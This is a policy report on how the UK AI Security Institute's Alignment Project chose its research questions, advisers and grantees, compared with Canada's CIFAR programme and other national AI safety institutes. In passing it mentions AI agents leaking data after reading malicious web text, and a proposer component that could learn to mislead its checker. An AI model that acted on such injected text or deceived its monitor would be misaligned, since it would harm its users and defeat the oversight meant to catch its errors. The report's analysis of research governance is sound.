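Readers of the forum could see who had written the list, but in the introduction on its own website, AISI mentioned "our collaborators" without naming them. An economist who had never visited the forum would probably have assumed that civil servants wrote the whole list.

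### The seven expert advisers

| Adviser | Post listed by AISI | Other role relevant to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute | Founded LawZero, which won a grant |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and research director at the Simons Institute | |
| Zico Kolter | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Chairs OpenAI's safety committee |
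| Sydney Levine | Visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind | |
| Andrea Lincoln | Assistant professor of computer science at Boston University | |
| Marcelo Mattar | Assistant professor of psychology and neural science at New York University | |
| Buck Shlegeris | Chief executive of Redwood Research | Co-wrote the list on AI control |

The advisers' fields cover much of the call. Goldwasser and Lincoln are theorists, and Mattar and Levine study the mind. None of the seven is an economist, although the call had a section on economic theory and at least two grants went to economists.

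In the only published sentence on their remit, AISI says the advisers "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project. AISI does not seem to have published terms of reference, minutes or declarations of interest, so outsiders can't tell how often the advisers meet, whether AISI pays them, or whether it has to respond to their advice. Boston University's announcement, *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute's Alignment Project*, quotes the government's press release and adds nothing about her duties.

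The UK government has described the advisory board's role inconsistently. In July 2025 it called the project "guided by" the board and "led by" AISI. By February 2026 it was calling the project "led by" the board, which would normally mean that the board makes the decisions. The earlier wording is more likely to be right, because AISI's application guidance mentioned the advisers once, in a list of who was involved, and gave them no part in selecting the projects.

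It isn't certain that all seven are advisers. A version of AISI's page updated in 2026 still had "TBC", usually short for "to be confirmed", after Levine's name. This may be left over from a draft, because the government had listed her as a board member since the launch.

The page also has a supportive statement from each of the seven advisers. Lincoln's and Goldwasser's are oddly alike. Both begin by saying they believe solutions are necessary, and both praise "approaches that seek to get provable guarantees of alignment". Perhaps one borrowed from the other, or AISI sent them both a draft. Because the statements are endorsements, they reveal little about what the advisers told AISI in private.

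It is also unclear how much work there has been for the advisers to guide. AISI announced them on the same day as its list of questions, so most of them may have joined too late to change it, although Shlegeris co-wrote part of it. They had no stated role in choosing the grants, so any influence they had on the first round must have been informal. AISI later decided it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

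The same government has been more open about another group of experts, the international panel that advises Bengio. It commissioned him to chair the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science, and its *International AI Safety Report* notice includes principles and procedures for the panel. Governments nominate the panel's members, so it is a more formal body than AISI's group of advisers and had a greater need for written rules. But Britain also has a general code of practice for scientific advisory committees, under which members should declare their interests and committees should publish minutes. AISI may not regard its seven advisers as a committee of that kind, even though the government calls them a board.

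One argument for keeping things informal is that a mathematician who can spare two hours a month may be happy to take a phone call but unwilling to join a committee with agendas and minutes. AISI could still have published half a page on what it asks the advisers to do and how it handles their other interests.

### The grant to LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. When AISI announced the winners, it described three projects, including LawZero's Scientist AI, which aims to build a system that is safe by design.

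The first part concerns what a model learns from the web, where facts, opinions and lies can look much the same. LawZero is developing a "contextualization" system that tracks where a piece of text came from and how far to trust it. If a mining company's website states that its dam is safe, an ordinary model may learn that the dam is safe. A model that is also given the source can learn that the company claims the dam is safe, which is true whether or not the dam is safe.

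AISI also hopes this will reduce the risk of models picking up bad behaviour from human writing. A model that reads a manipulative sales pitch as an example of how some people write might be less likely to write that way itself.

The second part divides the reasoning between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. For example, the first might suggest that a patient's rash comes from a new medicine, and the second might check whether the rash appeared before she started taking it. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals of its own, because a checker with goals could approve whichever hypotheses served them.

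A weakness of this design is that the first component could learn to write readable but misleading hypotheses that convince the checker, much as a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The project still fits the call well, and its pairing of a proposer with a checker resembles the debate methods that AISI was developing itself.

An overlap between adviser and grantee is not evidence of improper influence, and nothing public suggests that Bengio took part in the decision. The overlap could easily have happened by chance. If each of the seven advisers had a link to one application, and each application had the average 7.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would win is 1 − 0.925^7, or about 42%. Leading researchers' groups presumably do better than average, and with a 15% chance each, the figure would be 68%.

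Of the seven publicised projects, only LawZero's comes from an organisation run or founded by an adviser. This is little evidence about the other 53 projects. AISI has published the full list of winners, so readers can check the remaining advisers in the same way, although the list might not include every student or co-author on a team.

In its answers to applicants' questions, AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but it didn't explain what counted as a conflict or what it would do about one. Funders usually ask a reviewer with a link to an applicant to declare it and leave the discussion. If AISI applied that rule to its advisers, Bengio would have had no say on LawZero's proposal. A separate rule kept Research Sponsors off the final panel, but it did not cover advisers.

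Leaving the room would not have removed every advantage either. Assessors knew who the applicants were, because the form asked for names and earlier work. Some of AISI's staff presumably knew Bengio through his work for the British government. They may have rated LawZero highly because he is one of the most accomplished researchers in AI, which is a fair reason, or because it is awkward to reject a colleague. Even an honest assessor might find it hard to tell which reason had affected her score.

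AISI could have dealt with some of the doubt when it announced the grants. Its announcement named Bengio as LawZero's founder, and the government's press release named him as an adviser to the Alignment Project, but neither mentioned both roles. If Bengio took no part in the decision, AISI could have said so in a sentence.

Such a sentence can be short, as a recent American case shows. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose conjecture AISI had included in its call, and he also advises the American government's AI testing body, which tests OpenAI's products. A footnote to the announcement states that in his government role he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all evaluations of models. His conflict is much more direct than Bengio's, so a public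 statement was more necessary.

### Advisers with links to AI companies

Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), almost a year before AISI named him as an adviser. He also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. According to O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), the committee has four members and can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. Since OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, Kolter has sat on the non-profit's board and attended the company's board meetings as an observer.

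OpenAI became a coalition funder in February 2026, so Kolter, an OpenAI board member, was by then advising a project that OpenAI helped to pay for. AISI and the government listed only his university post, even in the press release that announced OpenAI's money. Transformer had mentioned his board seat in its report on the launch, but someone who read only the official pages would not have known about it. Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and is its chief technical adviser, according to Datadog's *Zico Kolter*.

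Kolter's job at OpenAI may be a reason to want his advice, because the chair of a company's safety committee hears about problems before most academics do. O'Brien reports that Kolter's concerns include AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text on the internet, a problem similar to the hidden instructions that AISI worries about. But Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential, and he presumably has to be equally discreet with AISI.

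Kolter would have a conflict of interest if AISI asked him whether to fund work that might embarrass OpenAI, such as a university group's proposal to show that the company's method of supervising its agents is easy to defeat. He would be unusually well placed to judge whether the plan would work, but he would also have a duty to an organisation with an interest in the result. AISI could ask someone else about that proposal and still use his advice on the rest.

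Levine's case is different because her employer, Google, has not joined the coalition and so isn't paying for the project. Google still has an interest in which problems academics solve, since it could use the solutions. The same is true of any company that builds AI, and AISI would lose a lot of practical knowledge if it excluded advisers from all of them.

There are also few people to choose from. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" when the project opened. Specialists in a small field also tend to have worked together. For example, Kolter co-wrote AgentHarm, the set of tests for AI agents that AISI helped produce, with Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the three German researchers who later won a grant. If AISI had ruled out everyone with a link to its staff, an applicant or an AI company, it would have had hardly any alignment researchers left to ask.

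This is a good argument for using people with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain why AISI has not published those conflicts. The argument is also weaker for some parts of the call. Thousands of people work on complexity theory or game theory, and AISI chose those fields partly because most people in them had never worked on alignment. AISI could have found a game theorist with no ties to it, the applicants or the companies to judge an economics proposal, and may have done so.

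### What company funders can influence

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project amid questions over digital sovereignty* (2026) raised a concern in its headline about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A British public body was taking money from American companies whose models it also tests.

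The companies' most direct power was the right to score proposals by their own criteria, which every coalition funder had. AISI does not seem to have said which funders used it. For example, a project to find new ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models could have been in scope, because AISI accepted projects on new threats as well as on defences. A low score from Anthropic would not necessarily have kept the project from being funded, because there were other funders. But having many funders does less to stop a company from spending its own share on the projects it likes best.

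Funders that scored proposals would also have read them. The 101 full applications contained unpublished ideas from some of the best researchers in several fields, and a company could have learned which ideas looked promising months before publication. Applicants agreed that AISI and its partners could process the data on their forms, but many may not have realised that an AI company might read their plans. There is no sign that any company misused what it read.

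A company's money might also affect whether researchers can publish their results. When applicants asked whether they would need permission to publish, AISI replied that it would depend on the type of project and the funder, and that they should check. Academics usually expect to publish freely. A researcher planning to criticise OpenAI's methods would want to know in advance whether OpenAI was paying for her project, but the public announcements don't match funders to projects.

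Under AISI's terms, grantees own what they invent but give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it. The project can pass that licence on to others, in principle including the companies. AISI may want this, since a new safety method does little good if no developer uses it, but the terms might not suit a small company that hoped to sell its method.

Free computing power could have a subtler effect, because researchers with small budgets tend to study whatever they can use for free. Transformer reported that the computing power would come from Anthropic as well as Amazon, and the UK AI Security Institute later offered grantees credits for using AI models through the developers' systems. If one company gives away more than its rivals, academics will probably find more of the flaws in its models, which may be uncomfortable for the company but also helps it fix them.

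The dates support OpenAI's assurance that its grant did not influence the selection. AISI had planned to decide by 19 November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution. However, AISI and OpenAI may have been in talks before the announcement.

OpenAI's reasons for giving are plausible too. It argued that independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans, and that companies have no particular advantage in some kinds of research. For a small sum by its standards, it also gained some goodwill from a government body that tests its models.

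But OpenAI's assurance covers only the first round. AISI already relies on companies to let it test their models, and if it annoys them it could lose their donations too. If AISI writes another list of questions, its staff will know that OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money last time. Even if nobody at OpenAI asked for anything, an official might leave out a question that a large donor would dislike, and an outsider comparing the two lists couldn't tell why it was missing.

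### Who had no visible part

AISI does not seem to have held a public consultation on its research agenda or the Alignment Project's call. It answered questions at its August 2025 webinar, but it had already published the list, and most of the questions were about budgets, deadlines and eligibility. Forum readers could comment on the list, which is useful for people who already follow alignment research.

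Critics of the agenda had no visible role, and all seven advisers publicly support the project. AISI had no reason to invite someone who thinks alignment research is pointless, but many people share its goal and doubt its methods. Someone who thinks mathematical guarantees will never apply to real AI systems, for example, could have asked AISI to explain why it expected otherwise before it spent the money. AISI may well have had these arguments internally, since its staff are open about the weaknesses of debate.

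Psychologists and economists had a place in the call, but there is little sign that sociologists, political scientists or anthropologists helped to shape it. AISI accepted non-technical applications, so researchers in those three fields could apply to work on its questions even if they had not helped to choose them.

Their absence may have affected how AISI wrote some of those questions. In its section on cognitive science, AISI lists "moral blind spots" among the errors people make when they judge a model's answers. Calling a judgement a blind spot requires a standard for what the person should have seen. Suppose raters in two countries disagree about whether an assistant should tell a woman's family that she is ill. A psychologist might look for the bias that explains the disagreement. An anthropologist would be more likely to ask whether either group had made a mistake, and whose view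 the developers should follow.

People outside research had an even smaller role. Most of them could not usefully comment on complexity theory, but they could say which risks they most want the government to reduce, or how much they would pay for protection against a rare disaster. Governments sometimes put such questions to a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot that hears from experts before it gives a view. An assembly takes months to organise and AISI was in a hurry, but one could still have helped with the main research agenda, where AISI had to choose between topics as different as cyber-attacks and attachment to chatbots.

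Cognitive scientists planned a more open discussion for 2026. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) describes a workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting, with a 35-minute panel on questions such as whether developers should move away from AI agents altogether. Small groups would then spend half an hour building a research agenda, and the organisers would close by describing opportunities, including AISI funding. The workshop was too late to affect the first round of the Alignment Project, and it left little time for the agenda, but it would at least give people who had not written AISI's list a chance to discuss which experiments the field was missing.

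## How do institutes in other countries set priorities and give grants?

AISI writes the questions for its grant schemes and runs most of the selection. Canada separates these jobs more clearly. Its government set up a safety institute but pays CIFAR, an outside research organisation, to write calls for proposals, arrange the reviews and award the grants. Australia's institute has added money to an AISI scheme. Several other institutes mainly test AI systems.

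### How Canada divides the work

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), it had $50 million to spend over five years, and an office in the industry ministry would oversee its research agenda. (Sums for Canada are in Canadian dollars, each worth a little over 50p.)

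Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes two streams of research. In the investigator-led stream, CIFAR funds outside experts. In the government-directed stream, the National Research Council, a federal research organisation, works with partners on projects that support the government's own priorities.

By late 2025 the government-directed stream had 13 projects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament. The projects covered deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents and ways of testing models.

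The split is close to the one Haldane's committee recommended in 1918, between research a department needs and research of more general use. AISI's grants have to serve both purposes at once.

CIFAR got $27 million of the $50 million to run its stream, which it calls independent. It is a registered charity that also runs much of Canada's national AI strategy, and its funders include the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec. As far as outsiders can tell, ministers don't choose its grantees, but CIFAR has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

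### Who sets CIFAR's themes

The Canadian government sets broad priorities, and CIFAR turns them into research questions. For 2025–26, the Canadian AI Safety Institute had three priorities: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how the systems work and affect the real world, and finding ways to make them safer. Almost any AI safety project would fit at least one of these.

CIFAR's October 2025 call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, used a longer list of topics, adding synthetic content (text, pictures, sound and video made by AI), AI alignment and the governance of risk. Applicants had to explain how their project addressed the institute's priorities, but CIFAR also welcomed creative topics outside the list.

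CIFAR used Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report as a guide for its first few months. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported on a webinar by the programme's two directors, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot and the law professor Catherine Régis. They planned to start with current and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, rather than the possible threat to humanity's survival from a far more intelligent AI. They also ruled out research on AI's energy use and other environmental effects, to save money for safety.

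In the same month as Lowey's report, British ministers announced that AISI would not focus on bias, which the Canadians had just named as one of their main concerns. A researcher who studied biased hiring software would have fitted the Canadian programme far better than the British one, though both institutes had "AI safety" in their names until the week of the announcement.

The directors work with a Research Council, which advises CIFAR on how to run the programme. CIFAR advertised three of the council's seats in late 2024. Anyone active in Canadian AI could apply with a CV and 250 words, and members would meet online monthly for a small annual fee. AISI has published nothing as specific about its seven expert advisers.

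*CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists 11 council members, including the two directors. One came from the National Research Council, so the government was represented. Eight belonged to one of Canada's three national AI institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. These institutes employ or support many of the country's best AI researchers, but many applicants also work there.

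### A call for social scientists

CIFAR aimed its October 2025 call at experts in the social sciences and humanities, who had the smallest part in AISI's call. The lead applicant had to be one of these experts, such as a sociologist, historian or lawyer. CIFAR encouraged teams to include a computer scientist and offered to help applicants find one. It offered up to $70,000 a year for up to two years.

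CIFAR's call has about 20 questions under four headings: governance, risk, ethics and synthetic content. One is what aligning an AI system with human values means in different cultures, a question an anthropologist might have added to AISI's list. CIFAR also invited scholars to examine the idea of "safety" and its history.

*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) announces eight winners, two more than CIFAR had expected to fund. One team wants to base AI governance on Indigenous traditions and test the result in a real community. Another will interview voters several times to find out whether they are easier to persuade once they are used to a chatbot.

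Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is studying AI systems that sound as if they care. A sympathetic tone may help a patient describe her symptoms, but it may also make her trust a poor diagnosis. Inzlicht plans to use signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. Suppose patients accept 90% of a chatbot's good advice and 30% of its bad advice. If a warmer tone raises both rates, the patients may only have become more trusting, but if it raises only the rate for bad advice, they have become worse at spotting bad advice.

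Economists and a computer scientist from Waterloo and Cornell want to let communities steer how a model behaves. Most methods record which of two answers a person prefers but not how much she cares. The team plans to use techniques like quadratic voting, in which each person gets a fixed number of credits and uses the square of the number of votes she casts on each question. With 100 credits, she could cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four questions.

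Doubling one's votes takes four times as many credits, which discourages people from exaggerating. But the rule also rewards people who create fake accounts. Four votes from one account take 16 credits, while one vote from each of four accounts takes only four in total. A company that let the public vote online on its chatbot's behaviour would probably face this problem within the first week, so the researchers are right to make resistance to manipulation one of their aims.

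### How CIFAR scores proposals

The Research Council and external experts evaluated the October 2025 proposals, using five weighted criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Range of disciplines in the team | 10% |

Applicants to the Alignment Project had to pass every criterion. CIFAR's weights let a proposal make up for a weakness. A historian working alone might get nothing for the range of disciplines, but she could still score 90 out of 100. (CIFAR might have had a minimum score for each criterion, but it didn't mention one in the call.)

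The weights also help less established researchers. If a famous professor gets full marks for research excellence and a junior lecturer gets 40%, the professor leads by only nine points out of 100. Societal impact is worth 35 points, so the lecturer can overtake the professor by scoring 26 percentage points higher on it, which adds 9.1 points.

The drawback is that CIFAR gives the most weight to impact, which is the hardest criterion to judge in advance. Reviewers can check a publication list, but they can't know whether a study of chatbots will change government policy in three years. This may favor applicants who make bold promises over those who are honest about their chances of success.

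CIFAR did not say in the call who would make the final decision, or what council members should do when a colleague applied. The second omission matters because Canada has so few specialists. Sheila McIlraith, a council member, won one of the programme's first ten grants in June 2025. So did Bengio, whose report had guided the choice of topics. CIFAR may have used different rules in that round, and both are obvious candidates for a grant, so their success is not a sign of favouritism. But it would have been useful for CIFAR to explain how it handled the overlap, as it would have been for AISI with its grant to LawZero.

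The first ten grants all went to teams with at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whom CIFAR already supports through the national AI strategy (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). CIFAR may have made this a condition of the first round, or the chairs may have written the best proposals in the short time available. CIFAR had named its council only on 3 February, and proposals were due on 27 February. In the second round, which was open to faculty at any Canadian university, CIFAR identified a chair in only two of the eight teams. The change in the rules probably did more to bring in new people than advertising would have.

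### What CIFAR has paid for

CIFAR had announced 24 projects by the end of March 2026.

| Announced | Scheme | Projects | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst Grants | 10 | $100,000 for one year |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | $700,000 over two years |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | $165,000 for one year, with a second year possible |
| March 2026 | Catalyst Projects for social sciences and humanities | 8 | Up to $70,000 a year for up to two years |

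The 2025 grants add up to $2.4 million, the same figure that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) gives. The first year of the Alignment Project grants and a little over $1 million for the social scientists bring the total to roughly $4.1 million, or 15% of CIFAR's $27 million. By then more than a quarter of the institute's first five years had passed. CIFAR also has to pay for staff, meetings and support for young researchers, so it isn't necessarily behind schedule, but it had plenty left to award.

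Some of the first Catalyst Grants funded work similar to what AISI wanted. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, is using debate between AI agents to improve how they reason about social rules. Bengio's project aims to train an AI to find the hidden reasons behind what people say, and to use it as a safety monitor for AI agents. The project sounds closely related to LawZero's Scientist AI, which the Alignment Project funded later. Two funders backing similar work can be wasteful, but a small first grant from one can also give the other some evidence for its own decision.

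The Solution Networks give investigators the least control over research direction of any part of the investigator-led stream. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), a notice for the university's staff, describes a call for proposals on two fixed topics: the risks of synthetic content, and AI safety in the Global South. CIFAR would reject proposals that were purely technical or whose main aim was to advance a field of study. It wanted teams of up to six people to build something that others could use.

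The two networks CIFAR funded in November 2025 match the two topics exactly. But the notice's deadline is April 2026, so CIFAR may have repeated the call with the same topics, or the university may have reused an old description.

One network is building a free tool to help courts detect fake evidence. In *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025), Maura Grossman, one of the network's directors, points out that a person might go to jail depending on whether a video is real. She wants the tool to identify when its results are uncertain, which is essential in a courtroom. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time and a court checks 1,000 videos, of which 20 are fake. It would catch 19 of the fakes but also flag 49 of the 980 real ones, so a judge who rejected every flagged video would throw out more real evidence than fake.

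The other network is studying Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify Pidgin as abuse, so a social media company that uses one to moderate posts may delete harmless ones. The researchers will build the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin, with help from a network of citizens in Nigeria. Canada's International Development Research Centre is partly funding the project, which would have been difficult to fit within AISI's list of priorities.

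### Canada's part in the Alignment Project

Canada has also paid for research on questions that AISI wrote. In July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced a C$1 million partnership with Britain to fund research on AI alignment. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) specifies that the money was for Canadian research. The sum is about £540,000, or 2% of the £27 million that the Alignment Project eventually raised.

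Canada took part through CIFAR, which funded four Canadian researchers who had applied to AISI alongside everyone else. The four grantees were also promised computing resources and expert support. Because AISI ran the competition, CIFAR didn't have to write questions about complexity theory or recruit people to read 800 applications.

The drawback is that Canada had little visible influence over the questions. Like any coalition funder, it could score proposals by its own criteria, but it is unclear from the announcements whether it did so or who made the final decision on the four Canadian grantees. Amii, where two of the grantees work, wrote only that they were among four Canadians chosen for funding (Amii, 2026).

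Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes the projects:

| Researcher | Project |
|---|---|
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Using game theory to guarantee that groups of AI agents stay under control |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Finding out whether extra training can reliably correct a model that misbehaves after release |
| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Using simulated particle physics to study how models learn |
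| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Estimating the risk of very rare failures |

The grants are $165,000 each (about £90,000), near the bottom of the Alignment Project's range. Four of them cost $660,000 in the first year and would cost $1.32 million if CIFAR extended them all for a second. Neither total matches the $1 million figure, perhaps because CIFAR expects to extend only some of the grants or counted other costs.

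Kahn is working on AISI's question about how a model's error falls as computing power grows. This is hard to study with web text because nobody knows exactly what produced it. But a physicist who simulates particle collisions chooses the underlying numbers, such as a particle's mass. She can train a model on the results and check whether it has learned the mass or only how to imitate the data.

Jiang is working on AISI's problem of disasters that are too rare to show up in tests. If a model passes all n tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So to show that a model fails less than once in ten million conversations, a company would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

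Statisticians can estimate the rate of failures that are too rare to see in ordinary testing. Suppose one conversation in a million includes a certain kind of trick question, and the model fails on one trick question in 100. The overall failure rate is one in 100 million. Testers who used ordinary conversations would probably never see a failure, but if they tried 10,000 trick questions they would see about 100. They could then multiply the failure rate on trick questions by how often such questions occur. The method depends on knowing how common the trick questions are and not missing another kind that is even more dangerous. Jiang argues that people who test language models underuse tools for rare events, which is plausible, since insurers and nuclear engineers have needed them for decades.

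Kong's project could be useful even if it fails. If he finds that extra training does not reliably correct a misbehaving model, companies would know to look for more fundamental safeguards.

LawZero, based in Montréal, also won an Alignment Project grant, but not one of the four that CIFAR funded. Another funder presumably paid for it, so Canadian researchers probably received more than those four grants.

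### The new money in 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched a national AI strategy that plans for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models. The strategy includes another $50 million for the institute, as much as its original budget, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported that the safety institute and the three national AI institutes would receive more than $200 million in total.

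The money is for work on emerging risks, technical research and evaluations. Some of it may go to CIFAR for grants, but governments usually do evaluations themselves or hire contractors to do them. If most of the money goes to evaluations, the Canadian AI Safety Institute will become more like AISI, with a large testing staff and a grant programme beside it.

### The joint money for research on synthetic content

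The institutes have also tried to set priorities together. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, the American government announced more than US$11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content. There was no common fund. Each contributor promised to spend its own money through its own programme:

- South Korea promised US$7.2 million over four years through its AI safety institute.
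- The United States promised US$3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, partly for research on synthetic content and partly to help other countries use AI safely.
- Australia promised A$2.2 million a year through CSIRO, its national science agency.
- The Knight Foundation, an American charity, promised US$3 million in grants.

The Trump administration began to dismantle USAID in early 2025 and closed it that July, so the agency is unlikely to have spent the American share as planned. South Korea and Australia were less exposed because they had promised to use their own research organisations. Having no common fund has this advantage, but it also meant that nobody was responsible for the total.

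Canada and Australia led the work on the shared research agenda and published it in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) includes priorities such as building safeguards into models, improving techniques for identifying AI-generated content, and understanding what happens as such content spreads online.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describe their *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* as a reference for planning their own work and a way to encourage others to fund research. The agenda does not commit anyone to provide funding. AISI hoped its own agenda would serve similar purposes, but it also had grants to offer.

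Canada has come closest to putting the shared agenda into practice. CIFAR made synthetic content one of the four headings in its October 2025 call, linked to the agenda, and asked how well labels for AI-made content work in real life. The courts project is on the same subject. But CIFAR had been planning to work on synthetic content since at least February 2025, before the agenda came out, so it might have funded much of this anyway.

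### Australia and its new institute

Australia helped write the network's agenda before it had its own safety institute. Its government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. By February 2026, the institute had joined the Alignment Project as a coalition funder.

The Australian AI Safety Institute joined AISI's scheme after AISI had published its questions and was due to have chosen the winners. It can't have had much influence over either, unless it was involved long before the announcement. Joining an existing scheme still makes sense for an institute that is only a few months old, because writing a good call for proposals takes specialists it may not have hired yet. The announcements don't give the size of its contribution, so it is impossible to tell whether the contribution was substantial or mainly symbolic.

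### Institutes that test, order work or publish guidance

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the most capable models, has paid outsiders through contracts. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, split into six parts, including ones on chemical and biological risks, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

A contract gives the funder more say than a grant does over what the work is for. If the AI Office needs a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, it describes the test and pays the bidder who makes the best offer. The bidder can't switch to a more interesting question halfway through, as a professor with a grant often can. This is a pure case of Rothschild's customer-contractor principle. Contracts suit a regulator, which needs results it can use against a company, but they are a poor way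 to find new ideas.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (which has the same initials as Canada's institute) its name and new tasks. These included agreeing voluntary tests with companies, studying whether models could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and assessing foreign AI systems. The tasks were instructions for the center's own staff, not a list of questions for grant applicants. Other American agencies, including the defence research agency DARPA, fund outside research on AI.

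Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology. It has published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them to find weaknesses. Guides can influence what companies do without any grants, because companies can learn from them what a careful developer would check.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government laboratory, so it can give a problem to engineers in the same organisation. AISI would have to hire engineers or find them at a university.

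Singapore's government gave the role of safety institute to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Singapore also hosted the conference that led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in May 2025. More than 100 people took part, and they produced a broad list of research problems in three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. The list draws on far more people than AISI's agenda, but a list that so many people can agree on is bound to leave out some hard choices. It was also meant for the whole field rather than for applicants to a particular fund.

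The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI programme, named research themes and then chose which projects to fund, as AISI does. In October 2024 it chose eight projects, on themes such as reducing bias, auditing algorithms and making models forget what they have learned. The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute later, in January 2025, and said it would work through a network of universities and other partners.

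The table compares the arrangements for paying outside researchers whose terms are clearest.

| Country or body | Who writes the priorities | Who selects | Money | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (Alignment Project) | AISI, with outside collaborators | A panel and a board whose members AISI has not named | £27 million | Expert reviewers, and any coalition funder that wished to score |
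| Canada (CIFAR's own calls) | The government sets broad priorities and CIFAR writes the questions | CIFAR | About $3.4 million of its $27 million by March 2026 | Research Council and external experts, in the October 2025 call |
| Canada (government-directed projects) | The government | The government | Part of the original $50 million | Not described in the government's summaries |
| Canada (share of the Alignment Project) | AISI | AISI's process, with CIFAR's part unclear | Up to $1 million | As for the Alignment Project |
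| Australia (share of the Alignment Project) | AISI | AISI's process | Not announced separately | As for the Alignment Project |
| EU AI Office (contracts) | The AI Office | The AI Office | About €9 million offered in 2025 | Competitive bidding rather than peer review of grants |

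## What happens when the body that sets priorities also picks the grantees?

AISI wrote the questions for the Alignment Project and then ran the grant competition to answer them. Defenders of the Haldane principle would want researchers outside the department to run at least the competition, but a funder can have good reasons for doing both.

One of AISI's research questions is whether people can stay alert while checking an AI system's actions. The specialist who wrote it can tell a proposal that would answer it from one that uses the same words to study something else. She doesn't have to explain the question to a panel, which saves time. She can choose projects that fit together, such as one on software engineers and one on bank staff, even if the two highest-scoring proposals are both about engineers. She can also use the results when she next advises a company on monitoring its systems.

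But the specialist may have asked the wrong question. AI systems may soon act too fast for even an alert person to check. If an applicant says so, the specialist may mark the proposal as off-topic, while applicants who guess her views will write them into their plans. She will find it easiest to trust people she has worked with. In two years, she may also help decide whether the programme succeeded.

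Economists have tested several of these claims, mostly on American medical and energy research.

### Experts know more about their own field, and favour it

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asks committees of scientists to score its grant applications. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) found that these scientists favour work close to their own but are also better at judging it. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

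An earlier draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that scored them. It counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so reviewers might favour people they had cited simply because those people were better. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members. For some applicants, more of those members were permanent ones, who serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members. If the applicants were otherwise equally good, any difference in their success should come from having influential reviewers in their area.

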